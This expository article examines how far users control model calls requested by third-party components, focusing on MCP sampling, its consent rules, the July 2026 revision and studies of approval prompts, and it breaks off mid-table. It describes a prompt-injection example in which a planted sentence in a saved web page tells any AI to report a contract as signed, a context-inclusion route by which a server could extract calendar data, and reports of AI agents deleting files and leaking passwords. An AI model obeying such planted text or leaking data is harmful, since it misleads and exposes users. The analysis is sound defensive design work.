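# User control over AI model calls made by third-party components

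## What it means for a user to control a model call

A user of an AI application controls model calls to the extent that they decide when a language model runs on their behalf, on what text, and at whose expense. The question of control arises because AI applications now accept third-party servers, extensions and plug-ins. These fetch documents, search databases or send messages, and some can also trigger a model call with a prompt that the user did not write and may never see.

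The host is the AI application the user works in, such as a chat app or a code editor, and it has access to a model. A component is third-party software that the user connects to the host. A model call is one run of a language model on a given prompt, returning one response. A tool call is a model's request that a component perform an action, such as reading a file or sending a message. Model calls and tool calls are easy to confuse because they tend to alternate. The response to a model call may be a tool call, and the component that carries it out may then need another model call to finish the job.

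The best-documented case is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced it in late 2024. A component that connects to a host this way is called an MCP server. MCP's documents also mention clients, which are connectors inside the host, one per server, and count as part of the host for questions of control. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* puts downloads of MCP's software kits at more than 400 million a month. That figure doesn't measure how many people use them, but the standard is clearly in wide use. Its public rules include a feature called sampling, which lets a server request a model call from the host. MCP's July 2026 revision deprecated sampling, but the designers built it around user approval, so it is a good place to look for what they meant by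 control.

Suppose a user has connected a note-taking server to a chat application and asks it to summarise the 12 files in a project folder. The host sends this request to the model, which responds with a tool call to the note-taking server, a tool the user did not pick. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) points out that a developer's code determines when a library runs in an ordinary program, whereas the model's output determines which tools run and when in an MCP application. The server now reads the 12 files. A language model still has to summarise them, and this can happen in three ways.

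### Three routes to a model run

With sampling, the server writes a prompt (an instruction to summarise, followed by the files) and asks the host to run the user's model on it. The host runs the model and returns the response. The user pays through a subscription, a quota or a metered account. The Model Context Protocol's guide to client features presents the purpose of sampling as letting servers do AI work without "paying for AI models". The server, the host and the model provider all have the prompt, but the user sees it only if the host displays it. The host can refuse the request, and so can the user if the host asks first.

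On the returned-text route, the server returns the text of the 12 files as the result of the tool call, the host adds it to the conversation, and the model the user is already talking to summarises it in its next response. The server has supplied most of the prompt for that model call, though few people would say it caused the call. The user pays for the whole prompt, usually again on each later turn while the files stay in the conversation. The host can see the whole prompt, but the server should see only its own contribution, because the Model Context Protocol's architecture rules keep the full conversation history with the host. The user's chance to stop this comes before the tool call, because the next model call follows automatically once the files are in the conversation.

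How often do users get that chance? Majeed and her or his colleagues' survey is the best available count.

Majeed and colleagues examined 1,723 MCP applications with public code on GitHub and found that only 37.2% hold a tool call until the user approves it. ChatMCP does this with a dialog that stays open until the user allows or cancels the call. NextChat does not ask for approval; it passes the model's request straight to the server and writes a log entry. The 37.2% figure covers tool calls, not model calls, and counts small and popular projects equally. But on the returned-text route, approval of the tool call is the only gate. If an application doesn't ask for approval, the user can at best switch off the server or the tool beforehand, which 77.2% of the applications allow.

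On the own-key route, the server sends the 12 files to a model provider using its own key (the credential that tells the provider whose account to charge). Whoever operates the server pays, and may recover the money through a subscription fee. The prompt goes directly from the server to the provider, so the host never handles it and can't show it to the user. The user can do little more than refuse the original tool call or disconnect the server. Developers have reason to like this arrangement. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026), the proposal behind sampling's deprecation, argues that direct integration gives servers "full control over model selection, parameters, and streaming".

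A user may not be able to tell from the finished summary which of these happened. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, observes that a typical MCP deployment involves more parties than a user and an application. On the own-key route, for example, the 12 files go to the server's model provider, and their summary then goes to the user's model provider.

### Five questions

"Control" is a coarse word for all this, since a user can have it over one aspect of a call and lack it over the rest. It helps to split it up:

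1. Does the call happen at all?
2. What text goes to the model?
3. Which model runs, and at what cost?
4. What comes back to the component?
5. Can the user find out afterwards?

A user may accept one part of a model call and object to another. They may want the folder summarised but object to including a doctor's letter it contains. They may also approve every word of the prompt without knowing that the host will run its most expensive model on it. What the server gets back matters little if it already holds the files, but matters a good deal if the prompt also contains material from elsewhere. A server can use a field in its sampling request to ask for context from the user's other servers, though the host may ignore the field and MCP now discourages its use. Finding out afterwards still matters when the user had no say in the rest, because people can't dispute a bill or disconnect a server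 over a call they don't know about.

Who settles each question depends on the route:

| Question | Sampling | Returned text | Server's own key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the call happen? | The host, and the user if the host asks | It follows from the tool call | The server |
| What text goes to the model? | The server drafts it; the host may change it or let the user do so | The host assembles it; the server supplies the files | The server |
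| Which model, at what cost? | The host picks; the user pays | The model already in use; the user pays | The server picks; its operator pays |
| What comes back to the component? | The response, after any review | Nothing directly, though a later tool call may carry some of it | The whole response |
| Can the user find out? | If the host keeps a record | Partly, from the conversation | Only if the server's operator discloses it |

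### The goal as MCP states it

The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) sets out four principles, on user consent and control, data privacy, tool safety, and "LLM Sampling Controls". The general rule on consent is that "users must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations." It dates from the first revision, which the Model Context Protocol (2024) project released in November 2024. For model calls, the rule is that "users must explicitly approve any LLM sampling requests." The specification adds that users should control whether sampling happens, the prompt, and which results the server can see.

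That list covers three of the five questions. It leaves out the choice of model. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) rules, a server can name models it would prefer, but the host makes the final choice and may or may not let the user make it instead. The list also leaves out whether the user can find out about a call afterwards.

In the specification, words like "must" and "should" have technical force only in capitals, and the security principles use them in lower case. The specification also says that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so implementers SHOULD build robust consent flows into their applications. The capitals make this a formal recommendation. The sampling rules have the same strength. Since the Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024) page, they have recommended that a person be able to deny requests, edit prompts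 and review responses, while leaving the interface to the host. The guide to client features calls human control "not a requirement". A host that runs every sampling request silently would therefore go against a stated principle and several recommendations, but would not break any technical requirement.

The response a server receives contains the generated text, the model's name and the reason the model stopped. No field shows whether a person approved anything. The protocol probably could not do much better on its own, because a dishonest host could fill in such a field falsely.

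The Model Context Protocol's draft of the July 2026 revision keeps the other three principles and the admission about enforcement, but omits the principle on sampling. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the deprecation of sampling but not the removal of that principle. Sampling stays in the specification for at least another year, so under the draft's wording only the general consent rule would cover it. That rule applies to "all data access and operations", which presumably includes a model call on someone's private notes, but the omitted principle was more explicit.

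### What is at stake for the user

A model call can expose private content. Every route sends the 12 files to a model provider, and on the own-key route the user may never have heard of that provider. Under MCP's privacy principle, hosts must obtain the user's consent before they expose user data to servers or send resource data elsewhere. These duties fall on the host, so the principle does not cover what a note-taking server does with notes it already holds.

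A server's sampling requests also use up the user's money or quota. If the server sends one request for each of 12 files and one more to merge the results, a single instruction from the user leads to 13 model calls on the user's account, on top of the host's own. A server can also use sampling to run the model in a loop with tools, and MCP only recommends that hosts limit the rate of requests and the number of rounds.

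The model call can also affect later answers, which is the least obvious reason control matters. The summary comes back into the conversation as the result of the tool call, and the user's model processes it along with the next question. Suppose one of the 12 files is a saved web page in which someone has planted a sentence telling any AI system to describe a certain contract as signed. A model may treat that sentence as a command rather than as data, which security researchers call prompt injection. The user's model would then answer later questions using a summary that a stranger has manipulated.

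A user who asks for a summary settles only the aim. The request arguably implies consent to using a model, since a summary plainly takes one, but the user has not decided which company receives the doctor's letter or whether the summary justifies 13 calls. The user may not have asked for a summary at all. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers announced that the July revision lets a server send requests to the host only while it is handling a request from the host, so that each one traces back to something the user "(or their agent)" started. Under that rule, the user may have asked for something quite different, and the model's own tool call may have opened the folder along the way.

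### Control and safety

Control is different from safety, and a model call can have either without the other. Suppose the note-taking server uses the user's model to think up a tag for each file, without telling the user. This may cost pennies and harm nobody, but it is still unauthorised, because the user never agreed to it and might have refused. If the user instead reads through the prompt with all 12 files in it, misses the planted sentence, and approves, the user has authorised a call that does harm.

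MCP's guide to client features conflates the two. It states that human review "ensures" that server-requested calls cannot compromise security or reach sensitive data without explicit user consent. Read strictly, this means only that the user will have approved any compromise, which offers little protection. The guide also makes the review optional.

Van Gent considers the removal of sampling a net gain for security, because requests for model calls through the host create openings for prompt injection and leaks of private data. That may well be true for the host. But a server that still needs a summary will call a model with its own API key, and the user will have less control over that call than over one made through the host.

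## How a third-party server asks to use the user's model

A server with its own key can run a model without involving the host, but one that relies on sampling has to go through the host. The user can then intervene at two points, before the model runs and before the server receives the response. Suppose the note-taking server has read the first of the 12 files and is about to request a summary of it from the user's model.

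### Permission to ask

The server can ask only if the host has declared that it supports sampling, using a short entry in the technical data it sends to the server. Up to the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol, the host declared this once, when it opened the connection. Under the July 2026 revision, it repeats the declaration on every request. The host needs separate entries to accept sampling requests that involve tools or that ask for context from connected servers.

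A host can turn sampling off by omitting it from the capabilities it declares. Under the draft of Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, part of the July 2026 revision, a server MUST NOT send a host any type of request that the host has not declared support for. For a user who wants no third party running their model, this is the strongest protection in the exchange, because one setting covers every future request and nobody has to read a prompt. However, MCP doesn't require hosts to offer users such a setting. Hosts now declare support with each request, so a host could allow sampling when the note-taking server summarises a folder and withhold it when the same server runs a search.

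### What the server sends

The request consists mainly of a list of messages for the model. Each message contains text, an image or audio, and has a role, either "user" or "assistant". For the first file, the list might hold one message with the instruction to summarise and the full text of the file. Its role would be "user", even though the user did not write the instruction. The server can also include "assistant" messages, which appear in the model's input as its own earlier responses whether or not it produced them. A person reviewing the prompt therefore can't rely on the roles to tell who wrote each message.

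The server can add a system prompt, an instruction that sets the model's behaviour for the whole call. It can also describe the sort of model it needs, using three numbers between 0 and 1 for the importance of low cost, speed and capability, and a list of model names or parts of names in order of preference. The host matches these preferences against the models it has. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 sampling rules, a host without Claude models might treat a request for Claude Sonnet as a request for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because the server doesn't pay for the call, it has little reason to avoid giving capability a high number, even though this may cost the user a lot.

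Every request must also limit the length of the response in tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers charge for. The host MUST respect this limit. The limit gives the user some protection against very long responses, but the server sets it, and it doesn't restrict the length of the prompt. A request with a limit of 100 tokens can still send the model a 50-page document at the user's expense.

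The context field lets the server ask the host to add material to the prompt from that server or from every connected server. By default, the host adds nothing. The server can't read the added material directly, because MCP's principles deliberately limit what servers can see of prompts. But it does receive the response, which can repeat anything in the prompt. For example, a server could extract entries from a calendar server by requesting a summary "with any related appointments". *Sampling With Tools* (Chafik, 2025), a proposal adopted in the November 2025 revision, says the field's ambiguous definition makes sampling hard for hosts to implement in full.

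The host's freedom differs from field to field:

| Field | What the server sets | What the host does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Text, images or audio for the model | SHOULD let the user view and edit them |
| System prompt | An instruction for the whole call (optional) | MAY change or ignore it without telling the server |
| Model preferences | Priorities for cost, speed and capability, plus model names | SHOULD respect the names, but makes the final choice |
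| Token limit | The maximum length of the response | MUST respect it |
| Context inclusion | Whether to add material from connected servers | MAY change or ignore it without telling the server |
| Temperature, stop sequences, metadata | Randomness, text at which to stop, provider settings | MAY change or ignore them |

The host has most of this freedom. MCP recommends that users be able to review the whole request, but its recommendation on editing covers only prompts, and it is unclear whether "prompts" includes the system prompt. A user might edit the messages without ever learning that the host had replaced the system prompt.

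### The two reviews

The Model Context Protocol's (MCP) diagrams have shown the same two reviews since its first sampling rules in November 2024. In the first, the host shows the user the request, which the user can approve, edit or refuse. If the request includes a file containing a doctor's letter, the user can delete the letter before the model provider receives it. The server gets no notice of the edit.

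Under the Model Context Protocol's November 2025 rules, the host SHOULD return an error with the message "User rejected sampling request" when a user refuses a server's request to use the model. The error shows that a person refused, and the server can immediately send a reworded request. Under the July 2026 rules, the host doesn't need to reply to a refused request.

After the user approves, the host picks the model and runs it. A user who cares about cost may have to look for the model's name on the approval screen and refuse if that model is too expensive.

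In the second review, the host shows the user the model's response, and the user can approve or change it before the server gets it. By this point the user has paid for the call and the provider has the text, so a refusal only limits what the server learns. That matters mainly if the host added context from elsewhere, because the response may include something from it, such as a calendar entry, and this is the last chance to remove it. If the user rewrites the response, it is in effect still attributed to the model, since the reply has no field to show that a person edited it.

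The server then uses the response to finish the tool call. MCP gives the user no control over what else the server does with it.

### Duties and recommendations

The host has few firm duties in this exchange. It MUST declare support for sampling and MUST respect the token limit. Host and server both MUST handle sensitive data "appropriately", but the sampling rules don't define the word. The host doesn't have to ask the user, because both reviews are only recommendations.

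The November 2024, June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026 versions of the Model Context Protocol use the same words on sampling: there SHOULD always be a human who can deny requests, and hosts may use any interface.

MCP's opening principles were stricter for most of that time. The Model Context Protocol's November 2024 principles already required explicit approval of any sampling request, though nothing technical enforced this. The same sentence appears in the March 2025 text, of which Glama (2025) hosts a copy, and in the November 2025 version. The later principles omit it and have no section on sampling. The strict but nonbinding principle therefore coexisted with a weaker recommendation for at least a year, and the July revision seems to have ended the mismatch by removing the stricter text.

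A host could let users deny requests, as the sampling rules recommend, without getting the explicit approval that the principle requires. For example, it might run each sampling request after a five-second countdown with a cancel button. The user can deny the request, but if they are away, it runs without their explicit approval.

The softer wording is defensible because some hosts run scheduled jobs overnight with nobody at the screen, and a capitalised MUST would not have stopped a careless or dishonest host anyway. But it would have given users and reviewers grounds to call a silent host non-compliant. Under the current text, they can only say that it ignored a recommendation.

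Developers who learn sampling from the documentation of MCP's software kits may get an even weaker message. The Ruby documentation says only that clients "can implement user approval" before they forward a request. Another MCP document says that sampling puts the client "in complete control of user permissions and security measures". This is probably the most accurate description, since the client is part of the host. The March 2025 architecture rules (copy hosted by uithub, 2025) also make the host responsible for enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's authorisation decisions, so the user can decide only what the host chooses to ask.

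### Tools inside a sampling request

The first sampling rules did not support tools. A server that needed the model to look something up while responding could only imitate tool calls with complicated prompts, as Chafik points out. Chafik proposed letting servers offer tools to the model in a sampling request. A server could then run a loop in which the model calls a tool, receives the result and continues, "using the client's tokens (still under the user supervision)".

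Suppose the 12 files are full of abbreviations, and the server offers the model a glossary search. The exchange for one file goes like this:

1. The server sends the instruction, the file and a description of the glossary search.
2. The user reviews the request, and the host runs the model.
3. The model responds with a tool call, such as a search for "QBR".
4. The user reviews this response, and the host passes it to the server.
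5. The server runs the search and sends a second sampling request, which contains the original prompt, the tool call and the search result.
6. The user reviews the second request, and the host runs the model again.
7. The model responds with a summary, and the user reviews that too. If it responds with another tool call instead, the loop continues.

Because the server runs the search itself, the user's existing safeguards may not cover it. A host that asks for approval before tool calls normally does so when it is about to send a call to a server. Here the host is returning a response that the server requested, so the usual approval prompt need not appear. MCP's diagram includes a review of the response in step 4, but this review, like the others, is only recommended. A host that skips it would show the user nothing about the search.

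Step 4 also gives the user less control than it appears to. The glossary search is the server's own code, which the server could run at any time without consulting a model. If the user refuses to release the tool call, the server doesn't see the model's query but can still run the search. The user's review controls what information goes to the server, whereas in an ordinary tool approval the user decides whether the host sends the call at all.

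Under the July 2026 rules, a server's sampling request can include tools that the server has not registered with the host. This can mislead the user, who may see a call to a tool whose name is not among the server's listed tools. Rules the user has set for the listed tools may not apply to that call. One response can also contain several tool calls. In MCP's example, the model's response contains weather calls for both Paris and London, and the user reviews them together. The server can set a field that forces the model to use at least one tool.

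Chafik considered having the host run the tools instead, but left that for later. If the host called the server's own tools, the calls could presumably go through the usual approval prompts. Chafik also considered letting the user add tools from other servers on the approval screen, but warned that a user who enabled Gmail by mistake would give the requesting server access to private emails. The design MCP adopted avoids that danger because the server has to run any tools it offers. However, the host can't observe how the tools run. It can observe only the tool call and the result the server reports, so it can't verify that the result came from that call.

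### How much there is to review

Taking all of these reviews seriously is a lot of work for the user. If the model uses *n* rounds of tools before it produces its final text, the server sends *n* + 1 requests. Each request requires two reviews, so there are 2(*n* + 1) reviews in total. One round of tools requires four reviews, which matches MCP's diagram of the weather example.

Without tools, a single instruction to summarise the folder leads to 13 sampling requests and 26 reviews. If each file takes two rounds of tool use, such as a glossary search and a look at a linked note, the 12 files lead to 36 requests and 72 reviews, not counting the request that merges the summaries.

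The number of words the user has to read matters more than the number of clicks. Each follow-up request contains everything from the previous one plus the new tool call and its result, so the user repeatedly sees the same text. Suppose the first prompt for each file has 600 words, each round adds 400, and the user reads 240 words a minute. These numbers are made up but not excessive for short notes.

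| What the host shows | Words per file | Words for 12 files | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompts | 600 + 1,000 + 1,400 = 3,000 | 36,000 | 150 minutes |
| Only new text | 600 + 400 + 400 = 1,400 | 16,800 | 70 minutes |

Many people could summarise 12 short notes themselves in less than two and a half hours. The table covers only the time spent reviewing prompts. Reviewing the final summaries would take extra time, and reviewing tool calls would add a little more, although the host shows them again as part of the next prompt.

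The total length of the full prompts grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, because each new request repeats a longer history, while the new text grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. With five rounds per file instead of two, the user would need eight hours to read the full prompts (115,200 words) and 130 minutes to read only the new text (31,200 words).

A user who spent only ten seconds on each of the 72 reviews would finish in 12 minutes, but would have time to read 40 words of a prompt that averages 1,000 words in the two-round example.

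Showing only the new text is clearly the better design, but the host needs a record of what the user has already approved. The server assembles the history in each follow-up request and could alter a sentence that the user approved a minute earlier, so the host has to check that old text is unchanged before hiding it. However, one of the July 2026 sampling rules recommends that the list of messages in a request not be retained between separate requests. The rule doesn't specify whom it applies to or why, but a host that followed it literally would have no earlier copy to compare. Such a host could still keep a fingerprint of each approved message (a short code computed from its text, which changes if the text changes) and show the user any message whose fingerprint is new.

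The recommended cap on the number of rounds would also help, but MCP doesn't specify a number. A cap of two rounds would still leave the 72 reviews described above.

### How the July 2026 revision carries a request

Before July 2026, a server that needed the model during a tool call sent its own request to the host while the call stayed open. Körbächer (2026) writes in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* that such a request "borrowed the client's model". This arrangement is awkward for a service that runs on many machines, because the machine that receives the reply needs the details of the unfinished task. The operator needs either shared storage or a way to send each reply to the machine handling the task.

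The published version of the new rules, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), ends support for the old method and requires servers to use a new one. For the first file, it works as follows:

1. The host sends the tool call to the note-taking server.
2. The server returns an interim result, which contains a sampling request and usually a string of data in which the server has stored its progress.
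3. The tool call ends there. The host takes the sampling request through the reviews and the model call as before.
4. The host sends the tool call again, this time with the model's response and an unchanged copy of the string.
5. The server uses the string to resume the task and returns either the final result or another interim result.

With two rounds of tools, the host sends the tool call four times for one file. Under the rules, each retry is an independent request, but they don't specify whether a host that asks the user before every tool call should ask again before a retry. If it does, the user gets even more approval prompts.

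The user's formal control barely changes. The reviews come at the same points and remain recommendations, and the host still decides what to display. The rule that each sampling request must be tied to a request from the host also makes little difference in practice. Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests*, which proposed the rule, argues that users will understand that a request follows from an action they started. But a GitHub scan done for the proposal found only one project that broke the rule, and that project belonged to the proposal's author.

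Under the old method, a network timeout could close the connection while the user was still reading. The new method doesn't need to keep a connection open during that time, but the user may still face a time limit. The draft rules recommend that servers give the stored string a "short expiry" to prevent later reuse, so a user who spent 150 minutes on careful review might find that the server no longer accepts the result.

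Refusing a request is simpler than before because the host can just stop. The tool call has already ended, and servers MUST NOT assume that the host will comply or try again. Under the old method, a server could keep sending new requests while its tool call was open. A server can still ask repeatedly, but only if the host keeps retrying.

An interim result can also contain several requests. The server could send the first prompts for all 12 files together, and the host could show them on one screen. With two rounds of tools, this would reduce 72 interruptions to six, although the user would have just as much to read. It would also make partial refusal harder, because the draft rules require the host to construct the requested inputs before it retries the tool call. On a strict reading, a user who refuses the file with the doctor's letter also holds up the other 11.

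The string is opaque to everyone but the server. Hosts MUST NOT inspect or change it, so they can't explain it to the user. This seems harmless, since the string goes back to the same server that sent it. The safeguards around it protect the server against tampering by the host.

Users will encounter both methods for some time. The Model Context Protocol's TypeScript kit will support the old form of sampling for at least a year on connections that use the 2025 rules. The Python kit also still supports it, with a warning to developers, according to the protocol's *Deprecated features*.

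Under either method, code in the host determines whether the user sees anything. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* explains that, under the new method, the Ruby kit passes each sampling request to a handler, which is code the developer registers, and then sends the tool call again automatically. A developer who wants the user to review the prompt or the response has to build that into the handler.

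## What applications show at the approval step

The Model Context Protocol's first sampling rules recommended an interface that makes it "easy and intuitive" to review a request, lets users edit the prompt, and shows them the response before the server gets it. These are only recommendations, so each host's developer decides whether to ask for approval and what to show the user. A host can ask for approval before every request and still show the user very little information for judging it.

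### How many applications ask

Majeed and colleagues found that 638 of the 1,714 MCP applications with a clear result (37.2%) had code that blocks a tool call until the user answers. They ran 46 GitHub queries, which returned 21,355 repositories, and dropped tiny projects and those with fewer than ten stars. GPT-5 then picked out the applications that connect to MCP servers, and GPT-5 mini read up to 20 files from each to look for the approval code. When the researchers checked 30 applications by hand, 96.5% of the model's labels were right, so the figure is probably close for open-source projects. The sample leaves out closed commercial products.

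Most of the other applications rely on settings the user chooses in advance. In 40.0% of applications, the user can switch off servers or tools and the application keeps a log, but nothing stops an individual call. Another 20.0% have neither a switch nor an approval step.

In the study's two code examples, the difference between these groups is a couple of lines. NextChat's function for running a tool call writes a log entry and passes the model's request to the server. ChatMCP's equivalent first opens a dialog and sends the call only if the user approves it. NextChat uses an official MCP software kit, whereas ChatMCP's developer wrote the connection code from scratch, so using the official kit doesn't guarantee that the user gets an approval prompt.

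The study only establishes whether a prompt exists, so a dialog that shows every detail of the call and one that shows only "Allow?" and two buttons would both pass its test. The test also covers only tool calls, so an application that passes could still run sampling requests without prompting the user.

### Consent in Visual Studio Code

Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, lets both MCP servers and extensions use the models available through Copilot, its AI assistant. Kirschner, Peet and Leonhardt (2025) announced VS Code's support for sampling in June 2025 in *The Complete MCP Experience*. Visual Studio, a separate Microsoft product, supported sampling by September 2025, according to Microsoft's *Getting the most out of MCP in Visual Studio* (2025).

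According to VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, Copilot handles sampling requests while working on a task for the user, who approves them server by server. In Autopilot, a mode in which Copilot works more independently, the user must approve the server beforehand. Approval per server spares the user the dozens of reviews that the 12 files could require. But a user who approves the note-taking server's use of the model for the first file has presumably also approved it for the other 11 and for any glossary searches that follow.

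Copilot's runtime, the part that runs the model, treats the server's model preferences as hints. VS Code has controls over model access for its Local harness, another way of running an agent in the editor, but these don't apply to sampling requests that Copilot's runtime handles. A user who restricts the available models for the Local harness could wrongly assume that the restriction also covers a server's requests.

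VS Code's *Language Model API* requires the user's consent before an extension can use Copilot's models, and the editor asks for it in an authentication dialog. Developers should therefore select a model only in response to a user action, such as running a command, to help the user connect the dialog to that action. But the extension hands over its prompt only after it has selected a model, so a dialog shown at selection can't display the text that the model will receive.

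VS Code also asks the user to trust an MCP server when it starts for the first time. The dialog links to the server's configuration, and VS Code asks again if the configuration changes. A user who starts the server directly from the configuration file doesn't get the dialog. On macOS and Linux, the user can also put a local server in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach. VS Code then approves the server's tool calls automatically. That may be reasonable for calls that could damage files, but the sandbox doesn't check whether the user wants the returned text in a model's prompt. Automatic approval removes the user's only approval step before that text goes into the next model call.

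In each of these cases, the user approves a piece of software. This is useful, since a user who distrusts a server shouldn't run it. But a user can trust the note-taking server and still object to a particular prompt, such as one that contains a doctor's letter.

### What approval prompts display

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 production agent systems, mostly through public documentation, and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working. They also sorted the prompts by what the user sees. The systems include Claude Code, Devin and Cursor, which write software; Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the command line; and Manus, a general-purpose agent. Their categories describe prompts for agent actions, so the last column of this table is an illustration of how each might look for a sampling request:

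| What the user sees | Where Wang and colleagues found it | An equivalent for the 12 files |
|---|---|---|
| A bare question | ChatGPT Actions, Manus by default | "Allow the note-taking server to use your model?" |
| The raw command or call | Claude Code by default | The complete prompt for one file |
| The command and why it is risky | Gemini CLI, for wider permissions | The prompt, with a warning that it contains a whole file |
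| A comparison of old and new text | Claude Code's file edits, Devin's code reviews | Only the text added since the last approval |
| A plan | Devin | "12 summaries, then one merged summary" |
| A summary that opens into details | Cursor's admin settings, Copilot's agent mode | One line per file, each opening the full prompt |

Approval prompts in production systems are mostly for individual commands. Wang and colleagues found that these prompts are the least informative and often show only one line of raw command text. Prompts for file edits and whole plans tend to show more, but they appear less often. The researchers didn't test whether any of these displays help people make better decisions, and a particular product could differ from these findings because of undocumented features.

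Most people can read a sampling prompt more easily than a shell command. "Summarise this file in five sentences", for example, needs no technical knowledge. Showing the raw text may therefore be more useful here than in a coding agent, at least when it's short. But even a complete, readable prompt leaves out information the user needs.

### Who wrote the prompt

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, January 2026) reports that versions of three hosts, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, did not label prompts written by servers. Without a label, a user cannot easily tell that the instruction came from the note-taking server, because the server can give its own text the role "user".

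The host knows which server sent a request, since each server has its own connection. It could put "The note-taking server wrote this prompt" at the top of the screen without any change to MCP. But that label wouldn't identify who wrote each sentence, because the host receives the whole prompt as text from the server, even though the server's developer wrote the instruction to summarise, the user wrote most of the notes, and a stranger wrote the saved web page.

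If the host can read the project folder itself, it can compare the prompt with the files and mark the passages that match, leaving only the text the server added. For an ordinary summary, that text might be a single sentence, which the user could read in a few seconds. The comparison wouldn't expose a sentence planted in the web page, because that sentence is in the file.

### What the request will lead to

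Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of AI agents misusing their access to files. The reports cover deleted and overwritten files, leaked passwords, and security flaws that nobody had yet exploited. User review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval let actions through in 80 of those, and the approval prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports in both groups.

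In one example, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a word in a file outside the project folder. Codex responds with an approval prompt containing a dense shell script that checks that the file exists, edits it and searches the result. The prompt could easily show the actual effect, which is that one line changes from "hello" to "replaced". Short commands can be just as uninformative. A user who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever code is in that script, and the prompt shows none of it.

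These counts can't be used to estimate how often approval prompts fail, because people report disasters but not the times a prompt helped them refuse a bad command. Also, the researchers labelled only the first 100 reports themselves. An AI agent labelled the rest, and the researchers reviewed its work. Still, 31 reports are enough to show that coding agents have a real problem with uninformative prompts, which show people a command when they need to see its effect.

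Zhong and colleagues did not study sampling, but the same gap exists there because the prompt doesn't describe the effects of a model call either. Someone could read the first file's entire prompt without learning which company will receive it, what the call will cost, or that the server will follow up with a glossary search.

One system lets the agent work on a provisional copy of the user's files, shows the user what actually changed, and makes the changes permanent only if the user agrees. On 112 routine tasks, agents using this system matched the usual success rate of 99% and interrupted the user less often. The system still asks the user before sensitive reads, such as reading a password, because a read can't be undone.

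Only part of this would work for model calls. The host can hold back the model's response as it would a provisional file change, but by then the provider has the doctor's letter and the user has paid for the call. The user needs to see both consequences before the model runs, even if they are happy to read the summary later.

### How the request fits earlier ones

Suppose the user asks for a summary to share with colleagues, with nothing medical in it. The server requests a summary of each file, and the user approves all 12 requests without noticing that one is for the doctor's letter. The server then sends a request to merge the 12 summaries. The merge prompt is short and looks harmless, but one sentence in it, about a new dosage, comes from the letter. To spot the problem, the user has to connect that sentence with an earlier approval and with the original instruction.

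*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to help people connect an approval request to what the agent did earlier. In its main example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, so the request seems fine unless the reviewer knows what went into the file.

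The researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and asked them to decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The simplest screen briefly described the action. The second added the exact details of the call, and the third also included the user's original instruction and a full chronological log of events. The fourth, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected them to show the consequence, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows and the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to judge whether this broke the rule.

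| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

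Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. There were 27 fewer unsafe approvals with the full log than with the short description, and another ten fewer with the ledger, which connected the facts. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger may well be better than the log, but the study was too small to establish this.

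The ledger also didn't help when a violation depended on a link across several steps, which is where it seems most needed. People approved seven of 30 of these unsafe requests with the ledger and seven of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a chain that passes through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

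The study has other limits. The volunteers came from social media, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. Half of the requests were unsafe, whereas almost every request in ordinary use is harmless, so people may stop checking. The study also concerned agent actions such as sending files, so any benefit for sampling requests is a guess. It is a sensible guess because, as with report.csv, whether the merge prompt's contents are acceptable depends on where they came from.

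### A redesigned prompt for the 12 files

Hossain and colleagues designed the ledger to repeat the user's instruction word for word, show the exact action, state the combined consequence, and link every claim to evidence the user can check. A host could do all four for sampling with information it already has.

Suppose the note-taking server sends its first 12 requests together, as the July 2026 revision allows. As before, each prompt has 600 words, and each round of tool use adds 400. Suppose also that 600 words come to about 800 tokens, each response has a limit of 300 tokens, and the model costs $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. These prices are only for illustration. The first 12 calls then cost at most:

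12 × 800 × $3/1,000,000 + 12 × 300 × $15/1,000,000 ≈ $0.08

If every file takes two rounds of tool use, there are 36 calls, with 48,000 input tokens and up to 10,800 output tokens, which cost about 31 cents. The merge adds a cent or two. A prompt that showed only the first figure, which is accurate for the 12 calls, would mislead the user about the cost of the whole task.

The host could put the following on one screen:

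| Text on the screen | Where the host gets it |
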